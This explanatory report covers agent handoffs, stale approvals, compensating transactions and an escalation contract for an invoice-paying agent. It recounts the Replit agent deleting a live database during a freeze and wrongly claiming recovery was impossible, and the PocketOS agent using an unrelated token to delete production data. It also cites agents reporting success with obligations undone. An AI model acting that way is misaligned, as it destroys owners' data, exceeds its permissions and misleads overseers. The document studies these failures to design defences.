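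### Fixed progress and open obligations

Deng and colleagues divide a half-finished task into fixed progress and open obligations. Fixed progress consists of the choices somebody has confirmed, such as INV-42, and the effects that have already happened, such as the payment. Open obligations are the parts of the request still to be done, in this case sending the receipt. A confirmed choice is fixed even if the agent hasn't acted on it, so the successor can't switch to another invoice after the user has agreed to INV-42.

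A valid continuation has to meet three conditions:

- It can run from the state the work has actually reached.
- It preserves all the fixed progress.
- It completes every open obligation.

A plan that starts by picking INV-42 from the list of unpaid invoices fails the first condition, because the invoice is no longer on that list. Paying the invoice again fails the second, and reporting success without sending the receipt fails the third.

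A controller that checks each action, as HEM's does, can reject a second payment but can't detect a missing email, because it examines only the actions an agent proposes. Good notes don't reliably prevent omissions either. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave six models structured notes on 739 unfinished tasks. In one task, an earlier model had already changed the address on an order, and its successor had to avoid changing it again. The models met 79% to 93% of the individual requirements on average, but met every requirement in only 36.5% to 52.1% of the tasks. Even with the full history, the best model met every requirement in only 57.9% of the tasks.

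### A frozen contract, a full plan and live receipts

Deng and colleagues' method has three stages.

1. **Freeze a contract.** Before the successor proposes anything, software lists the fixed progress and the open obligations. It finds completed effects in the confirmations that tools returned, and finds obligations by comparing the user's request with what has happened so far. For INV-42, the contract requires delivery of the receipt and rules out another payment. The successor can't change the contract, so an obligation on the list can't disappear because the successor overlooks it.
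2. **Plan the whole remainder.** The successor plans everything that is left to do. Where possible, it tries the plan on a copy of the environment, in which sending an email has no real effect. The software then records which obligation each step covers and which earlier results it needs.
3. **Check the plan, then carry it out.** The software compares the entire plan with the contract before the agent makes any real change. It rejects a plan that pays again, omits the receipt or depends on information the agent won't have. Once the agent starts work, an obligation counts as complete only when the real system returns a matching confirmation, which Deng and colleagues call a live receipt. Success on the copy doesn't count.

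Checking the whole plan in advance matters most when an early step is hard to reverse. For example, an agent moving a passenger to another flight shouldn't cancel the old ticket until its plan includes a new booking it can complete. If a step fails during execution, the method stops without undoing the earlier steps. Another attempt needs a new contract based on the state of the work at that point.

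### Accuracy and cost

Deng and colleagues used five test environments. STATE-Bench has business tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, while τ²-Retail and τ²-Airline simulate customer-service conversations. ToolSandbox tests tool use in conversation, and Agent-Diff has tasks in business software. GPT-5.4-mini started each task, and the stronger GPT-5.5 took over if the method called for a handoff.

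| Environment | GPT-5.4-mini alone | GPT-5.5 alone | Both, with the method | Cost compared with GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STATE-Bench | 52.7% | 61.3% | 63.3% | 36% |
| τ²-Retail | 65.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 22% |
| τ²-Airline | 64.0% | 88.0% | 86.0% | 38% |
| ToolSandbox | 24.0% | 30.2% | 31.0% | 36% |
| Agent-Diff | 86.7% | 93.3% | 93.8% | 41% |
| *Average* | 58.5% | 69.6% | 70.8% | 34.6% |

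With a second pair, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, the method averaged 70.8% at 22.0% of the cost of using Sol alone, which averaged 70.0%. Sol alone was more than three points better in both customer-service environments. The method's main benefit is therefore lower cost, since its lead in accuracy is small and uneven. Part of the saving comes from using the strong model less often. GPT-5.5 took over in about 60% of tasks on average, and in only 20% in τ²-Retail.

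When Luna was paired with a stronger model from another company, either Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash, the pair scored about the same as the stronger model alone. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 started the tasks and Sol finished them, the pair scored 5.0 points below Sol alone. Deng and colleagues attribute this gap to the quality of the early work. Their method preserves confirmed choices without checking whether they were good, so if somebody had confirmed a fraudster's account for INV-42, it would preserve that too.

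To find out how much each stage contributes, Deng and colleagues added them one at a time, always starting from the same interrupted tasks.

| How GPT-5.5 took over | Average accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| With the frozen contract | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| With a plan for the whole remainder as well | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| With the check before acting as well | 70.8% | $38.80 |

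When GPT-5.5 took over directly, it did barely better than GPT-5.4-mini alone. This is a further sign of the disadvantage of taking over another model's work, which KC and Budathoki measured in coding tasks. The last stage improved accuracy the most. It also saved money because the software stopped poorly supported plans before they led to repeated attempts.

### The six missed obligations

Deng and colleagues prove that if the method reports success, the agent has satisfied the frozen contract. The proof assumes that the tool descriptions and checks are correct, that the live receipts are valid, and that nothing else interferes during the successor's turn. The proof doesn't guarantee that the method will find a workable plan.

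An agent that satisfies the contract has satisfied the user's request only if the contract lists every open obligation. In an audit, the contracts listed 62 of the 68 changes that the agents still had to make, or 91.2%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 82% to 96%. The six missed changes were ones that the request implied without naming what to change. Later checks blocked the agent in four of these cases, but in the other two it reported success with work left undone.

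Freezing the contract therefore prevents the successor from dropping an obligation, but it also preserves any omission in the contract. For example, "Settle INV-42 as usual" might imply sending the supplier a payment notice, and the software could miss this. A company whose agent pays invoices every day could reduce this risk by writing a standard list of obligations in advance, since these hardly vary between invoices.

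The checks did well in the audit. None of the 50 approved plans that Deng and colleagues examined led to an unsupported change, although this result is consistent with a true rate of up to 5.8%. The software rejected 43 plans, only two of them unnecessarily, and always before the agent had changed anything.

### When a person hands the work back

Deng and colleagues tested only handoffs from a cheaper model to a stronger one. The same three conditions should apply when a person returns a task to an agent, but this is an inference, and that case may be harder. A model's actions leave confirmations in the systems it uses, but a finance manager can agree to something by phone, and the contract could easily miss it. The manager should therefore have to record any decisions and remaining work when handing the task back.

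The agent also has to read what the person changed. Agentic AI Wiki's *Interruption, Steering & Handoff*, an undated and unsigned guide, warns that an agent resuming from its own memory may overwrite the person's correction.

Agents can also keep a person's edits when they shouldn't. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) made edits that conflicted with the task while nine coding models were working on the code, with a message attributing each edit to the user. The share of tasks solved fell by 7.7 percentage points on average, and in 63.3% of the failures Tan and colleagues examined, the conflicting edit was still active at the end. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each dropped by less than two points. Harmless edits lowered the results of the seven models tested with them by only 0.1 points on average, so the interruption itself wasn't the main problem.

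An invoice agent should therefore not reverse a manager's edit on its own or assume that the edit is correct. If an edit conflicts with the request or the approval, the agent should ask.

Software can force the agent to read the current version first. *Cassette-Editor* (Zeng and Zhong, 2026) describes a video editor that a person and an agent share. The editor refuses an agent's change unless the agent has read the latest version of the project. If the person edits the project while the agent is paused, that run can't continue. An accounting system could apply the same rule to supplier records and drafted transfers.

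### Approvals that go out of date

Changes other than a new bank account can also make an approval out of date. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000. It approves one for $4,800, but before it pays, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires a senior employee's approval. The old approval is still on file, so an agent that checked only whether an approval existed would go ahead with the payment.

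Bhadane and colleagues propose a controller that records the facts behind each approval and withdraws permission to act if any of them changes. Permission doesn't return if the fact changes back. In a replay of 42 scripted cases, 23 of the 43 proposed actions should not have gone ahead under the final facts. Of those 23, 15 took effect without rechecking and one took effect with it. Rechecking also raised the number of escalations from 5 to 14. The researchers wrote the cases themselves and compared the controller with a system that could not recheck anything, so the replay doesn't show how many wrong payments a company would avoid.

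The company has to choose which facts matter. Bhadane and colleagues also tried treating every change to a case as relevant. In five cases full of irrelevant events, this led to 74 repeat reviews and five needless cancellations, while a list of relevant facts led to none. But if the list for INV-42 left out the bank account, an approval for the old account would stay in force after the account changed.

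Another option is to give approvals an expiry time. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) estimate how long an approval will last by dividing the distance to a safety limit by the recent rate of change. In five simulated control systems, 3.4–24.7% of initially correct approvals had become invalid by the time they were used. The method reduced this to 0–1.8%. It suits quantities that change gradually, such as network delays. An approval for INV-42 would still need a recheck, because a bank account number changes all at once and could make the approval invalid within a minute.

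The approval must also cover the exact action. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tie each approval to the current state of the task and allow it to be used only once. When they removed the single-use rule, a reused approval caused a duplicate effect in all 20 trials. With the rule in place, the software rejected every reuse.

EU payment law has a similar requirement. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the code a customer uses to authorise an online payment must be specific to the amount and the payee. The bank may accept the code only once, and changing either detail invalidates it. The regulation allows exemptions for dedicated corporate payment systems that are at least as secure, so a company can't assume its bank will make this check for the agent.

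### INV-42 after two working days

Suppose the finance manager takes over the €18,400 invoice with the changed bank details on Thursday. The supplier's office is closed on Friday, so the manager can't call until Monday. The supplier then confirms that the account ending in 9026 is genuine, and the manager approves €18,400 to that account. Later in the call, the supplier takes €500 off the bill for damaged goods. The manager changes the drafted transfer, T-981, to €17,900 and hands the task back.

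The agent's checkpoint still contains €18,400, so if the agent resumed from there, it might "correct" the transfer to the full amount. The software should instead build a new contract from Monday's records.

| What to check | What Monday's records show | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Payments already made | None for INV-42 at the bank or in the ledger | The payment is still an open obligation |
| The manager's changes | T-981 reduced to €17,900 for damaged goods | The agent must not restore the old amount |
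| Supplier's account | Ends in 9026, with no change since the call | The phone check is still valid |
| Approval | €18,400 to the account ending in 9026, not yet used | It doesn't match the transfer |

The agent has to stop again, although the new amount is lower. The company could decide in advance that an approval also covers smaller payments to the same account, but the agent shouldn't make that decision itself. It can ask whether the manager approves €17,900 instead of €18,400, which takes seconds to answer and doesn't require another phone call. If the account had changed again after the call, the manager would have to repeat the phone check, even if someone had changed the account back.

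Once the manager approves €17,900, the software should recheck the account and the approval immediately before payment. Someone could still change the supplier record between that check and the payment, so the company should lock the record until the transfer has gone out. The lock won't protect against changes in the facts after the bank has the order. In Bhadane and colleagues' replay, the one harmful effect that got through came from an action that was valid when the software sent it but became wrong before it was complete.

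The bank's confirmation could also get lost. Suppose the agent submits the transfer on Monday but crashes before the response arrives, and nobody restarts it until Wednesday. By then, the idempotency key may no longer prevent a second payment. The payment company Stripe guarantees to keep keys for only 24 hours in version 1 of its API, while version 2 has a 30-day window, according to its *Advanced error handling*. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents used for office work, recommends inspecting what happened before deciding whether to retry.

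For version 1, Stripe tells developers that after 24 hours they should look up the payment rather than retry with the old key or a new one, and contact support if its status is still unclear. If the agent finds that the €17,900 has gone through, it must send the receipt without paying again, like the successor in Deng and colleagues' example.

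## The Replit database deletion and the limits of undoing

Deng and colleagues' method preserves whatever an agent has already done, but sometimes that work is harmful and somebody has to undo it. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live production database, then wrongly told the customer that recovery was impossible.

### Deletion during a freeze

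The customer was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was building an app by describing what he wanted and letting the agent write the code. The account published by SaaStr gives roughly this sequence:

1. Lemkin worked with the agent for nine days. He assumed that the test version of the app had its own database, but it shared one with the live version.
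2. He declared a freeze on all changes and repeated it to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters.
3. During the freeze, the agent ran some database queries that returned nothing. It then ran destructive commands.
4. The commands deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.
5. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible.
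6. Lemkin recovered the data anyway.

In an 18 July post quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, which probably means he started the rollback himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion two days later and called it unacceptable. Most of the other details come from Lemkin and his company.

Tom's Hardware reported that the agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking". A model gives such an explanation because somebody asks for one, so the explanation is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The shared database and the unenforced freeze are better established, and at least one of them would have to change to prevent a repeat.

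The freeze lacked the trigger that an escalation contract needs. It existed only as messages to the agent, and no software blocked a delete command until Lemkin approved it. Because the agent never stopped, it sent no context packet and didn't ask anyone to intervene. Lemkin was the obvious owner of the decision, but he learned of it only after the agent had carried it out. Of the parts of such a contract, only the checkpoint worked, but nobody had written down how to reverse a deletion, so the agent was Lemkin's first source of information about it.

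Within days, Replit began giving apps separate development and production databases and restricted the agent to the development one by default. It also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to Replit's internal documentation, and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but pointed out that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze when the agent is in its normal mode.

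According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback currently does not restore the database unless the user selects an extra option, which covers only the development database. Restoring production data takes a separate procedure. Somebody who clicked "rollback" after a deletion like Lemkin's would therefore get the old code back without the data. An escalation contract should name the restore procedure for each data store, because "roll back" alone is too vague.

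### PocketOS and the missing backups

A similar deletion happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates it to 24 April. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing.

The agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as saying that he had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it also gave permission to delete data. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's production data at Railway, its database host. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage.

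Railway confirmed the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explains that a customer who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the programming interface, where deletions took effect at once. The deletion also made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the newest backup he could recover was three months old.

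| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent reached live data | Test and live versions shared a database | A token with far wider rights than its purpose required |
| Where copies survived | In Replit's checkpoint system | With Railway, which also keeps disaster backups at another site |
| Who could restore them | The customer | Railway's staff |
| First information about recovery | The agent reported that it was impossible | Railway indicated that it was impossible |
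| Result | Recovered by 18 July, when Lemkin posted about it | Recovered by 27 April, about three days later |

To recover the data, Crane needed help from people outside his company, because he couldn't access the remaining copy himself. A company in his position should find out in advance whom to call at its provider and how long a restore takes. It should also keep at least one backup that the agent's credentials can't delete. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and to the backups.

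### A second source on recovery

The agent that caused the damage shouldn't be the only source on whether it is reversible. Replit's agent had no access to the internal documentation on backups, so it had no good basis for ruling out a rollback. The Stack found that Replit's public quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. A person who checked the guide could have corrected the agent in minutes.

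An agent might also make the opposite error and report that it has restored a database when half the records are still missing. The owner would then have no reason to look for a backup. Abdelwahab adds that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and may make things worse while trying to fix it. Work done after the deletion can also complicate a restore, because a rollback discards everything since the checkpoint.

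The PocketOS incident shows that a second person can be wrong too. Railway's first messages were discouraging, Tom's Hardware reported, even though the data still existed. The contract should therefore require a list of dated backups from the system that holds them, followed by a trial restore into a separate database. Until somebody has that evidence, the packet should list recovery as "not known", and the agent should have no write access.

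### A compensating step for every step

Each company recovered a copy of the data, so neither had to reverse the agent's actions one by one. An invoice agent can't rely on this, because restoring Thursday's database doesn't bring back money paid out on Friday.

Database researchers developed a method for this long before AI agents. In a conventional database transaction, either every change takes effect or none does, and other work may have to wait until the transaction ends, which can take hours. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, so that other work can run in between. If the steps don't all succeed, the system runs compensating steps to amend what it has partly done.

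Let *T*<sub>1</sub> to *T*<sub>n</sub> be the steps and *C*<sub>i</sub> the step that compensates for *T*<sub>i</sub>. A saga that succeeds runs

*T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T*<sub>n</sub>.

If it fails after completing step *j*, it runs

*T*<sub>1</sub>, …, *T*<sub>j</sub>, *C*<sub>j</sub>, …, *C*<sub>1</sub>.

The compensating steps run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Suppose the agent reserves €18,400 in the budget for INV-42, drafts the transfer and pays. If it released the reservation before getting the payment back, another invoice could use money the company no longer had.

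A saga doesn't fully restore the original state. arc42's *Saga Pattern* notes that audit records remain, as do any intermediate states that others have already seen. For instance, a colleague might see the reserved €18,400 and postpone an order, and releasing the reservation won't reinstate that order.

Undoing steps in reverse order can also be wrong for messages. If the agent's last step was to email the supplier that the payment was on its way, a strict saga would send a correction before trying to recall the payment, when the agent doesn't yet know whether the recall will work. For INV-42, it is better to recall the payment, wait for the result and then contact the supplier, using the phone number or address the company held before the change.

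### Undo software outside the model

Agents choose their steps as they go, so a developer can't write the whole saga in advance. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, solve this with software that logs each tool call and its result outside the model. When a call fails, the software first retries if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes back through the log and runs the compensating tool for each completed call. To cancel a flight, for example, it takes the confirmation number from the logged booking. Finally, the software tells the agent what it has undone.

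On complex problems, this used less time and fewer tokens than having a language model plan the recovery, by a factor of 1.5 to 8 or more. Keeping recovery outside the model also means the agent doesn't have to remember its steps correctly for them to be undone.

Two features of the software would be dangerous in a payment agent. First, if it finds no compensating tool, it treats the original tool as having no side effects. The rollback would then skip a payment tool that somebody forgot to pair with a recall. A safer default is to treat an unpaired tool as irreversible and involve a person. Second, the published rollback procedure covers every completed action in the agent's log. If the agent paid nine valid invoices and failed on the tenth, it could try to recall all nine, so the company should treat each invoice as its own saga.

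Compensation can fail. A bank may refuse a recall, or the money may have left the recipient's account. RAC reports such a failure to the user, and an escalation contract should name the person who gets that report and say what they can do next.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

For an escalation contract, it helps to sort the agent's actions by what remains after somebody tries to undo them.

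| Action | How to undo it | What may remain | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve €18,400 in the budget | Release the reservation | Almost nothing | Reversible |
| Draft a transfer | Cancel the draft | An entry in the log | Reversible |
| Pay a genuine supplier by mistake | Recall the payment or ask for a refund | Fees, delay and an awkward phone call | Compensable |
| Email a wrong payment date | Send a correction | The supplier has read the first email | Compensable |
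| Pay a fraudster | Try a recall, which may fail | The loss of €18,400 | Irreversible for planning purposes |
| Email customers' bank details to an outsider | None | The outsider has the details | Irreversible |

The same tool can fall into more than one class. A payment is compensable if the recipient will cooperate, and nobody knows whether the supplier will do so for INV-42 until the manager has called. Reversibility also depends on how the action is carried out. At Railway, deleting a volume was reversible for 48 hours if done on the website but irreversible if done through the API. The company therefore has to classify each action together with its circumstances and treat doubtful cases as irreversible.

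*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar division, with a middle class of partially compensable actions. It requires the company to classify actions when it writes its policy, and to explicitly authorise any that it can't compensate for. This is better than letting the agent classify an action just before taking it, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misclassify it.

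The class determines whether a step can come before the approval. Let *q* be the chance that the manager refuses, *L* the amount at stake and *r* the share the company could recover afterwards. If the agent acts first and asks later, the expected loss is

*q* × (1 − *r*) × *L*.

Suppose the manager refuses 20% of payments to newly changed accounts. For a drafted transfer, *r* is 1 and the expected loss is zero, so the agent can prepare the draft while it waits. For a payment of €18,400, the expected loss is €1,840 if half the money is recoverable and €3,680 if none is. Waiting for approval avoids that loss and usually only delays the payment.

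An irreversible step should also come after all critical validations, as Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction*, a guide for software designers, recommends. Microsoft calls the point of no return in a saga the pivot. A failure before the pivot leads to compensation, but the steps after it must go ahead, so each has to be safe to retry until it works. For INV-42, the payment is the pivot, and sending the receipt is a later step to retry if it fails.

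### Holding back effects with Cordon

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built Cordon, a research prototype that delays the pivot for an agent's whole task. It sits between the agent and its tools and handles the task in three phases.

1. **Prepare.** Changes to files go into a shadow copy, which the agent can read and continue working on. Messages, network requests and other outside effects go into an outbox, where they wait.
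2. **Validate.** Cordon examines all the waiting changes together, along with a record of which results the agent used to produce each one. It checks them against the user's request, the agent's authority and the company's policy.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

Checking the whole task catches problems that checking each step separately would miss. In one example from Cordon, an agent investigating a fault reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message to colleagues. Reading logs and sending messages are routine, but Cordon's record links the message to the key, even if the summary no longer reproduces the key exactly. An invoice agent could go wrong similarly by reading a new account number in an email, copying it to the supplier record and paying the account in the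 record.

Chen and colleagues ran an agent on 45 risky tasks, using only the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent caused harm in every task. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as permission rules and output filters, prevented the harm in 14 tasks, detected it afterwards in 5 and missed it in 26. Cordon prevented it in all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around the weaknesses of existing defences and built the stand-ins themselves, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

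Another test measured how well five scripted failures could be undone, with three trials of each. Cordon's rollback took a median of 4 milliseconds and left no stray changes, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. Two standard commands in Git, the version-control system most programmers use, left a median of 73 differences behind, and the task couldn't continue in any trial. With a clean-up command added, it could continue in 12 of 15. The other three failed because Git doesn't fully restore file permissions.

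The protection raised the average time for the risky tasks from 25.6 seconds to 31.4 when every request was approved. On ordinary tasks from two benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

A system like this might have helped in both deletions. In one test, Cordon holds and then discards a clean-up command that would delete an unusually large number of files. Cordon also blocks commands from using the network by default, which would have stopped the agent's request to Railway unless PocketOS had allowed it. But Chen and colleagues didn't test live databases at outside providers, and Cordon protects only actions that pass through it. Once it releases a payment from the outbox, the company has to rely on recalls and refunds.

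### Unwind, leave or terminate

People need to know which effects happened before they choose an outcome. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a recovery method that treats an unconfirmed effect as uncertain until the outside service supplies evidence. This matters for undoing as much as for retrying, because asking the supplier for a refund on INV-42 would be a second mistake if the bank never received the payment.

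Unwinding is right when the work no longer has a purpose, the completed steps have compensations that work, and undoing them does less harm than leaving them. If the manager refuses INV-42 before payment, the software can cancel the draft and release the budget without affecting anyone outside the company.

Partial work should stay in place when the completed steps are correct and useful by themselves. If an agent has made nine valid payments and the tenth invoice is doubtful, the nine payments should stand. Leaving work in place may also be better when others have begun to rely on it. If staff entered 200 genuine invoices after an agent deleted the supplier records, a full rollback would remove those invoices. Somebody could instead restore the backup to a separate location and copy back only the missing suppliers. The contract should still require an owner for the partial work and a list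 of what remains unfinished, or the work may be forgotten.

Termination removes the agent's authority but leaves its side effects in place, and a person must then decide whether to unwind them. It is appropriate when the agent has broken an explicit limit, when someone may have manipulated it, or when the task no longer exists. After the Replit deletion, the safe order would have been to remove the agent's write access and then start the recovery, as in HEM's termination steps. At PocketOS, closing the agent's session would have left a working token in a file, so the company would also have had to revoke the token.

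Restoring an old state can also give an agent back permission it has already used. If the software returns to a checkpoint from before the agent used the manager's approval, the approval may look unused, and the agent could pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, warns about this and found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any form of rollback. The company should keep its record of payments and used approvals outside the state that a rollback restores.

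The choice also has a deadline, because Railway's grace period lasts 48 hours and a bank recall becomes less likely to succeed as the money moves on. If an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening and the contract gives the owner until Monday morning to respond, the deletion will be permanent before the timeout rule applies. The owner's time limit therefore has to be short enough that the next person on the list can still undo the action.

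## A complete contract for an invoice-paying agent

A company has to choose many values before its invoice agent runs, including the owner's time limit. The contract below sets them for the agent that handles INV-42. All the values are illustrative and suit an invented company whose finance office works from 08:00 to 18:00 on weekdays. Another company would need its own limits, names and hours.

### The contract

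| Clause | Illustrative value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: amount | Stop before submitting a payment that would take the total for one invoice above €10,000 | A limit on each payment would allow two payments of €9,200 |
| Trigger: account | Stop before paying any amount to an account added or changed in the last 60 days, unless an owner has verified that account | By the break-even rule, even a €200 invoice can be worth reviewing if new accounts are often wrong |
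| Trigger: trouble | The agent may escalate at any time. Software escalates after three failures of one step, or 50 steps on one invoice | Agents often don't notice what they are missing |
| Trigger: emergency stop | Anyone in finance or purchasing can block all the agent's payments | Sato's protocol has no trigger for this |
| Context packet | The eight fields of the better INV-42 packet. Software won't send one that lacks the list of forbidden actions | Sun and colleagues found that the instruction to stop matters most |
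| Checkpoint | Invoice, amount, accounts, position, open question, receipts, payment key and software versions, saved to a database at each pause and before and after each payment | A checkpoint in memory disappears with the process |
| Separate records | Payments, used approvals and the current owner | Restoring an old checkpoint can make a used approval look unused |
| Owner and deputies | Finance manager, then financial controller, then finance director. The controller comes first if anyone suspects fraud. Nobody who changed the account may own the matter | A shared inbox has no owner |
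| Acceptance | The owner selects the source of the phone number and enters a time for the call | Hospitals use restatement to expose misunderstandings |
| Permitted decisions | Approve, approve with a changed amount or account, refuse and skip, report fraud, or postpone once by up to two hours | Sato's protocol has no general way to refuse one action |
| Scope of an approval | One payment of one amount to one account, valid until 18:00 on the next working day | Reused and outdated approvals cause wrong payments |
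| Time to accept | 30 minutes per person in office hours. For suspected fraud, 10 minutes per person at any hour | A bank recall becomes less likely to succeed as money moves on |
| Time to decide | Noon on the working day after acceptance. For suspected fraud, 30 minutes | The owner needs time to reach the supplier |
| Timeout rule | Offer the matter to the next person. After the last, hold the payment and restart the list at the next 08:00 or 13:00 | A late payment usually costs less than a fraudulent one |
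| Work during the wait | The agent continues with other invoices until 20 escalations are open | A queue grows quickly once requests outnumber reviewers |
| Checks before resuming | List completed and open work again from the bank and ledger, compare the transfer with the approval and the supplier record, lock that record, and pay with the original key | Deng and colleagues got better results by checking the whole remainder first |
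| Compensating steps | Cancel drafts, ask the bank to recall payments, wait for the result, then correct any messages. Release the budget only if the company owes nothing | A strict saga would correct the messages too early |
| Termination | On confirmed fraud, an attempt to get round a limit, or a withdrawn invoice. Software revokes the agent's access first and then cancels drafts | Closing a session can leave its credentials working |

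Ordinary software can enforce the packet clause. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* recommends giving the packet format a version number so that the recipient's software can reject a malformed packet. Sun and colleagues restored damaged notes except for one of four facts. The next model chose a forbidden action in 7.0% of runs when the missing fact was the instruction to stop, and in none when it was any of the other three.

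### Why each payment needs its original key

If the bank doesn't confirm a payment in time and the payment isn't in the account history, it may have failed or may still be in progress, so a retry could pay the supplier twice.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking the history can't solve this unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. Li also tested nine models on simulated services in 25,930 runs. When a check could reveal what had happened to a request, the leading models repeated a completed action in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still in progress, they repeated the action in 56%.

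Idempotency keys worked much better. When every action that changed something accepted a key, agents used keys in 98% of runs, and the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In *RetryBench* (2026), Li found no duplicates in 432 repeated requests that kept the original key. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key at first or changed it when they retried. In this contract, the payment software therefore creates and attaches the key, so the agent can't omit or change it.

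*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does not treat an expired key as grounds for a retry, so once the key has expired, the owner has to settle the matter with the bank.

### First run: the owner approves a different account

It is Thursday, and INV-42 falls due on Friday.

| Time | What happens | Saved state | Owner |
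|---|---|---|---|
| 10:41 | The agent drafts transfer T-981 to the account ending in 9026 and stops | T-981 drafted, nothing paid | None |
| 10:42 | Software sends the packet to the finance manager | Question open | None |
| 10:58 | The manager accepts and plans to call at 11:30 | Owner recorded | Finance manager |
| 11:34 | The supplier explains that 9026 is its dollar account. The manager approves €18,400 to its euro account, ending in 3358 | Approval for 3358, unused | Finance manager |
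| 11:36 | Software cancels T-981 and asks a second employee to verify the new number | T-981 cancelled | Finance manager |
| 11:50 | The second employee calls the supplier and updates its record. The agent resumes and drafts T-984 | T-984 drafted | Finance manager |
| 11:52 | Software makes its checks and submits T-984. The bank confirms the payment | Receipt saved, approval used | Finance manager |
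| 11:53 | The agent sends the supplier the receipt | Nothing left to do | Matter closed |

Approving a changed account is the riskiest decision on the list, because one person could use it to send €18,400 anywhere. A second employee therefore makes a separate call. The manager's digital signature must also cover the new account number, which Sato's protocol doesn't require.

Correcting the supplier record also changes the bank details, which would stop the agent again, so the trigger has an exception for accounts an owner has verified. The exception covers only the account number the manager approved, so the agent would still stop if the second employee mistyped it.

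The check before resuming includes the receipt because agents often omit such steps. Deng and colleagues' software rejected 43 plans, and 25 of those did not cover all the remaining work.

### Second run: nobody answers overnight

This time the agent reaches the invoice late on Thursday.

| Time | What happens | Saved state | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thu 17:20 | The agent drafts T-981 and stops. Software sends the packet to the finance manager | T-981 drafted, question open | None |
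| Thu 17:50 | Software offers the matter to the financial controller | Unchanged | None |
| Thu 18:00 | The office closes with 20 minutes of the controller's time left | Clock stopped at 20 minutes | None |
| Fri 02:10 | A server update kills the agent's process | Checkpoint still in the database | None |
| Fri 08:00 | Software looks up the bank and supplier records again and sends the controller an updated packet | Packet updated, clock running | None |
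| Fri 08:20 | Software offers the matter to the finance director | Question open | None |
| Fri 08:31 | The director accepts and plans to call at 09:00 | Owner recorded | Finance director |
| Fri 08:50 | The finance manager tries to accept Thursday's message, and software declines | Unchanged | Finance director |
| Fri 09:05 | The supplier confirms the account ending in 9026. The director approves €18,400 to it | Approval unused | Finance director |
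| Fri 09:07 | A new process loads the checkpoint. Software makes its checks and submits T-981, and the bank confirms | Receipt saved, approval used | Finance director |
| Fri 09:08 | The agent sends the supplier the receipt | Nothing left to do | Matter closed |

INV-42 had no owner for more than 15 hours, but only 71 minutes of that were during office hours. The gap did no harm because the agent had not paid anything and the bill wasn't due until Friday. If the bill had been due on Thursday, the company would have paid late. A company with many evening deadlines could have the agent start earlier in the day, which is cheaper than putting a finance manager on call every night.

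If someone claiming to work for the supplier had called at 08:40 to confirm the account, the director should still have called the number in the contract, because the caller could have been a fraudster.

### Third run: fraud after a part-payment

Suppose the supplier lets the company pay in two halves, a week apart. On Thursday the finance manager calls a number from a recent email but selects "signed contract" on the form. The person who answers confirms the new account.

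| Time | What happens | Saved state | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thu 11:06 | The manager approves the first half, €9,200, to the account ending in 9026 | Approval for €9,200, unused | Finance manager |
| Thu 11:08 | The agent pays €9,200 and drafts T-986 for the second half | €9,200 paid, T-986 not approved | Finance manager |
| Fri 14:10 | The real supplier calls purchasing to ask about its money and says that it has not changed banks. A clerk presses the emergency stop | All the agent's payments blocked | Finance manager |
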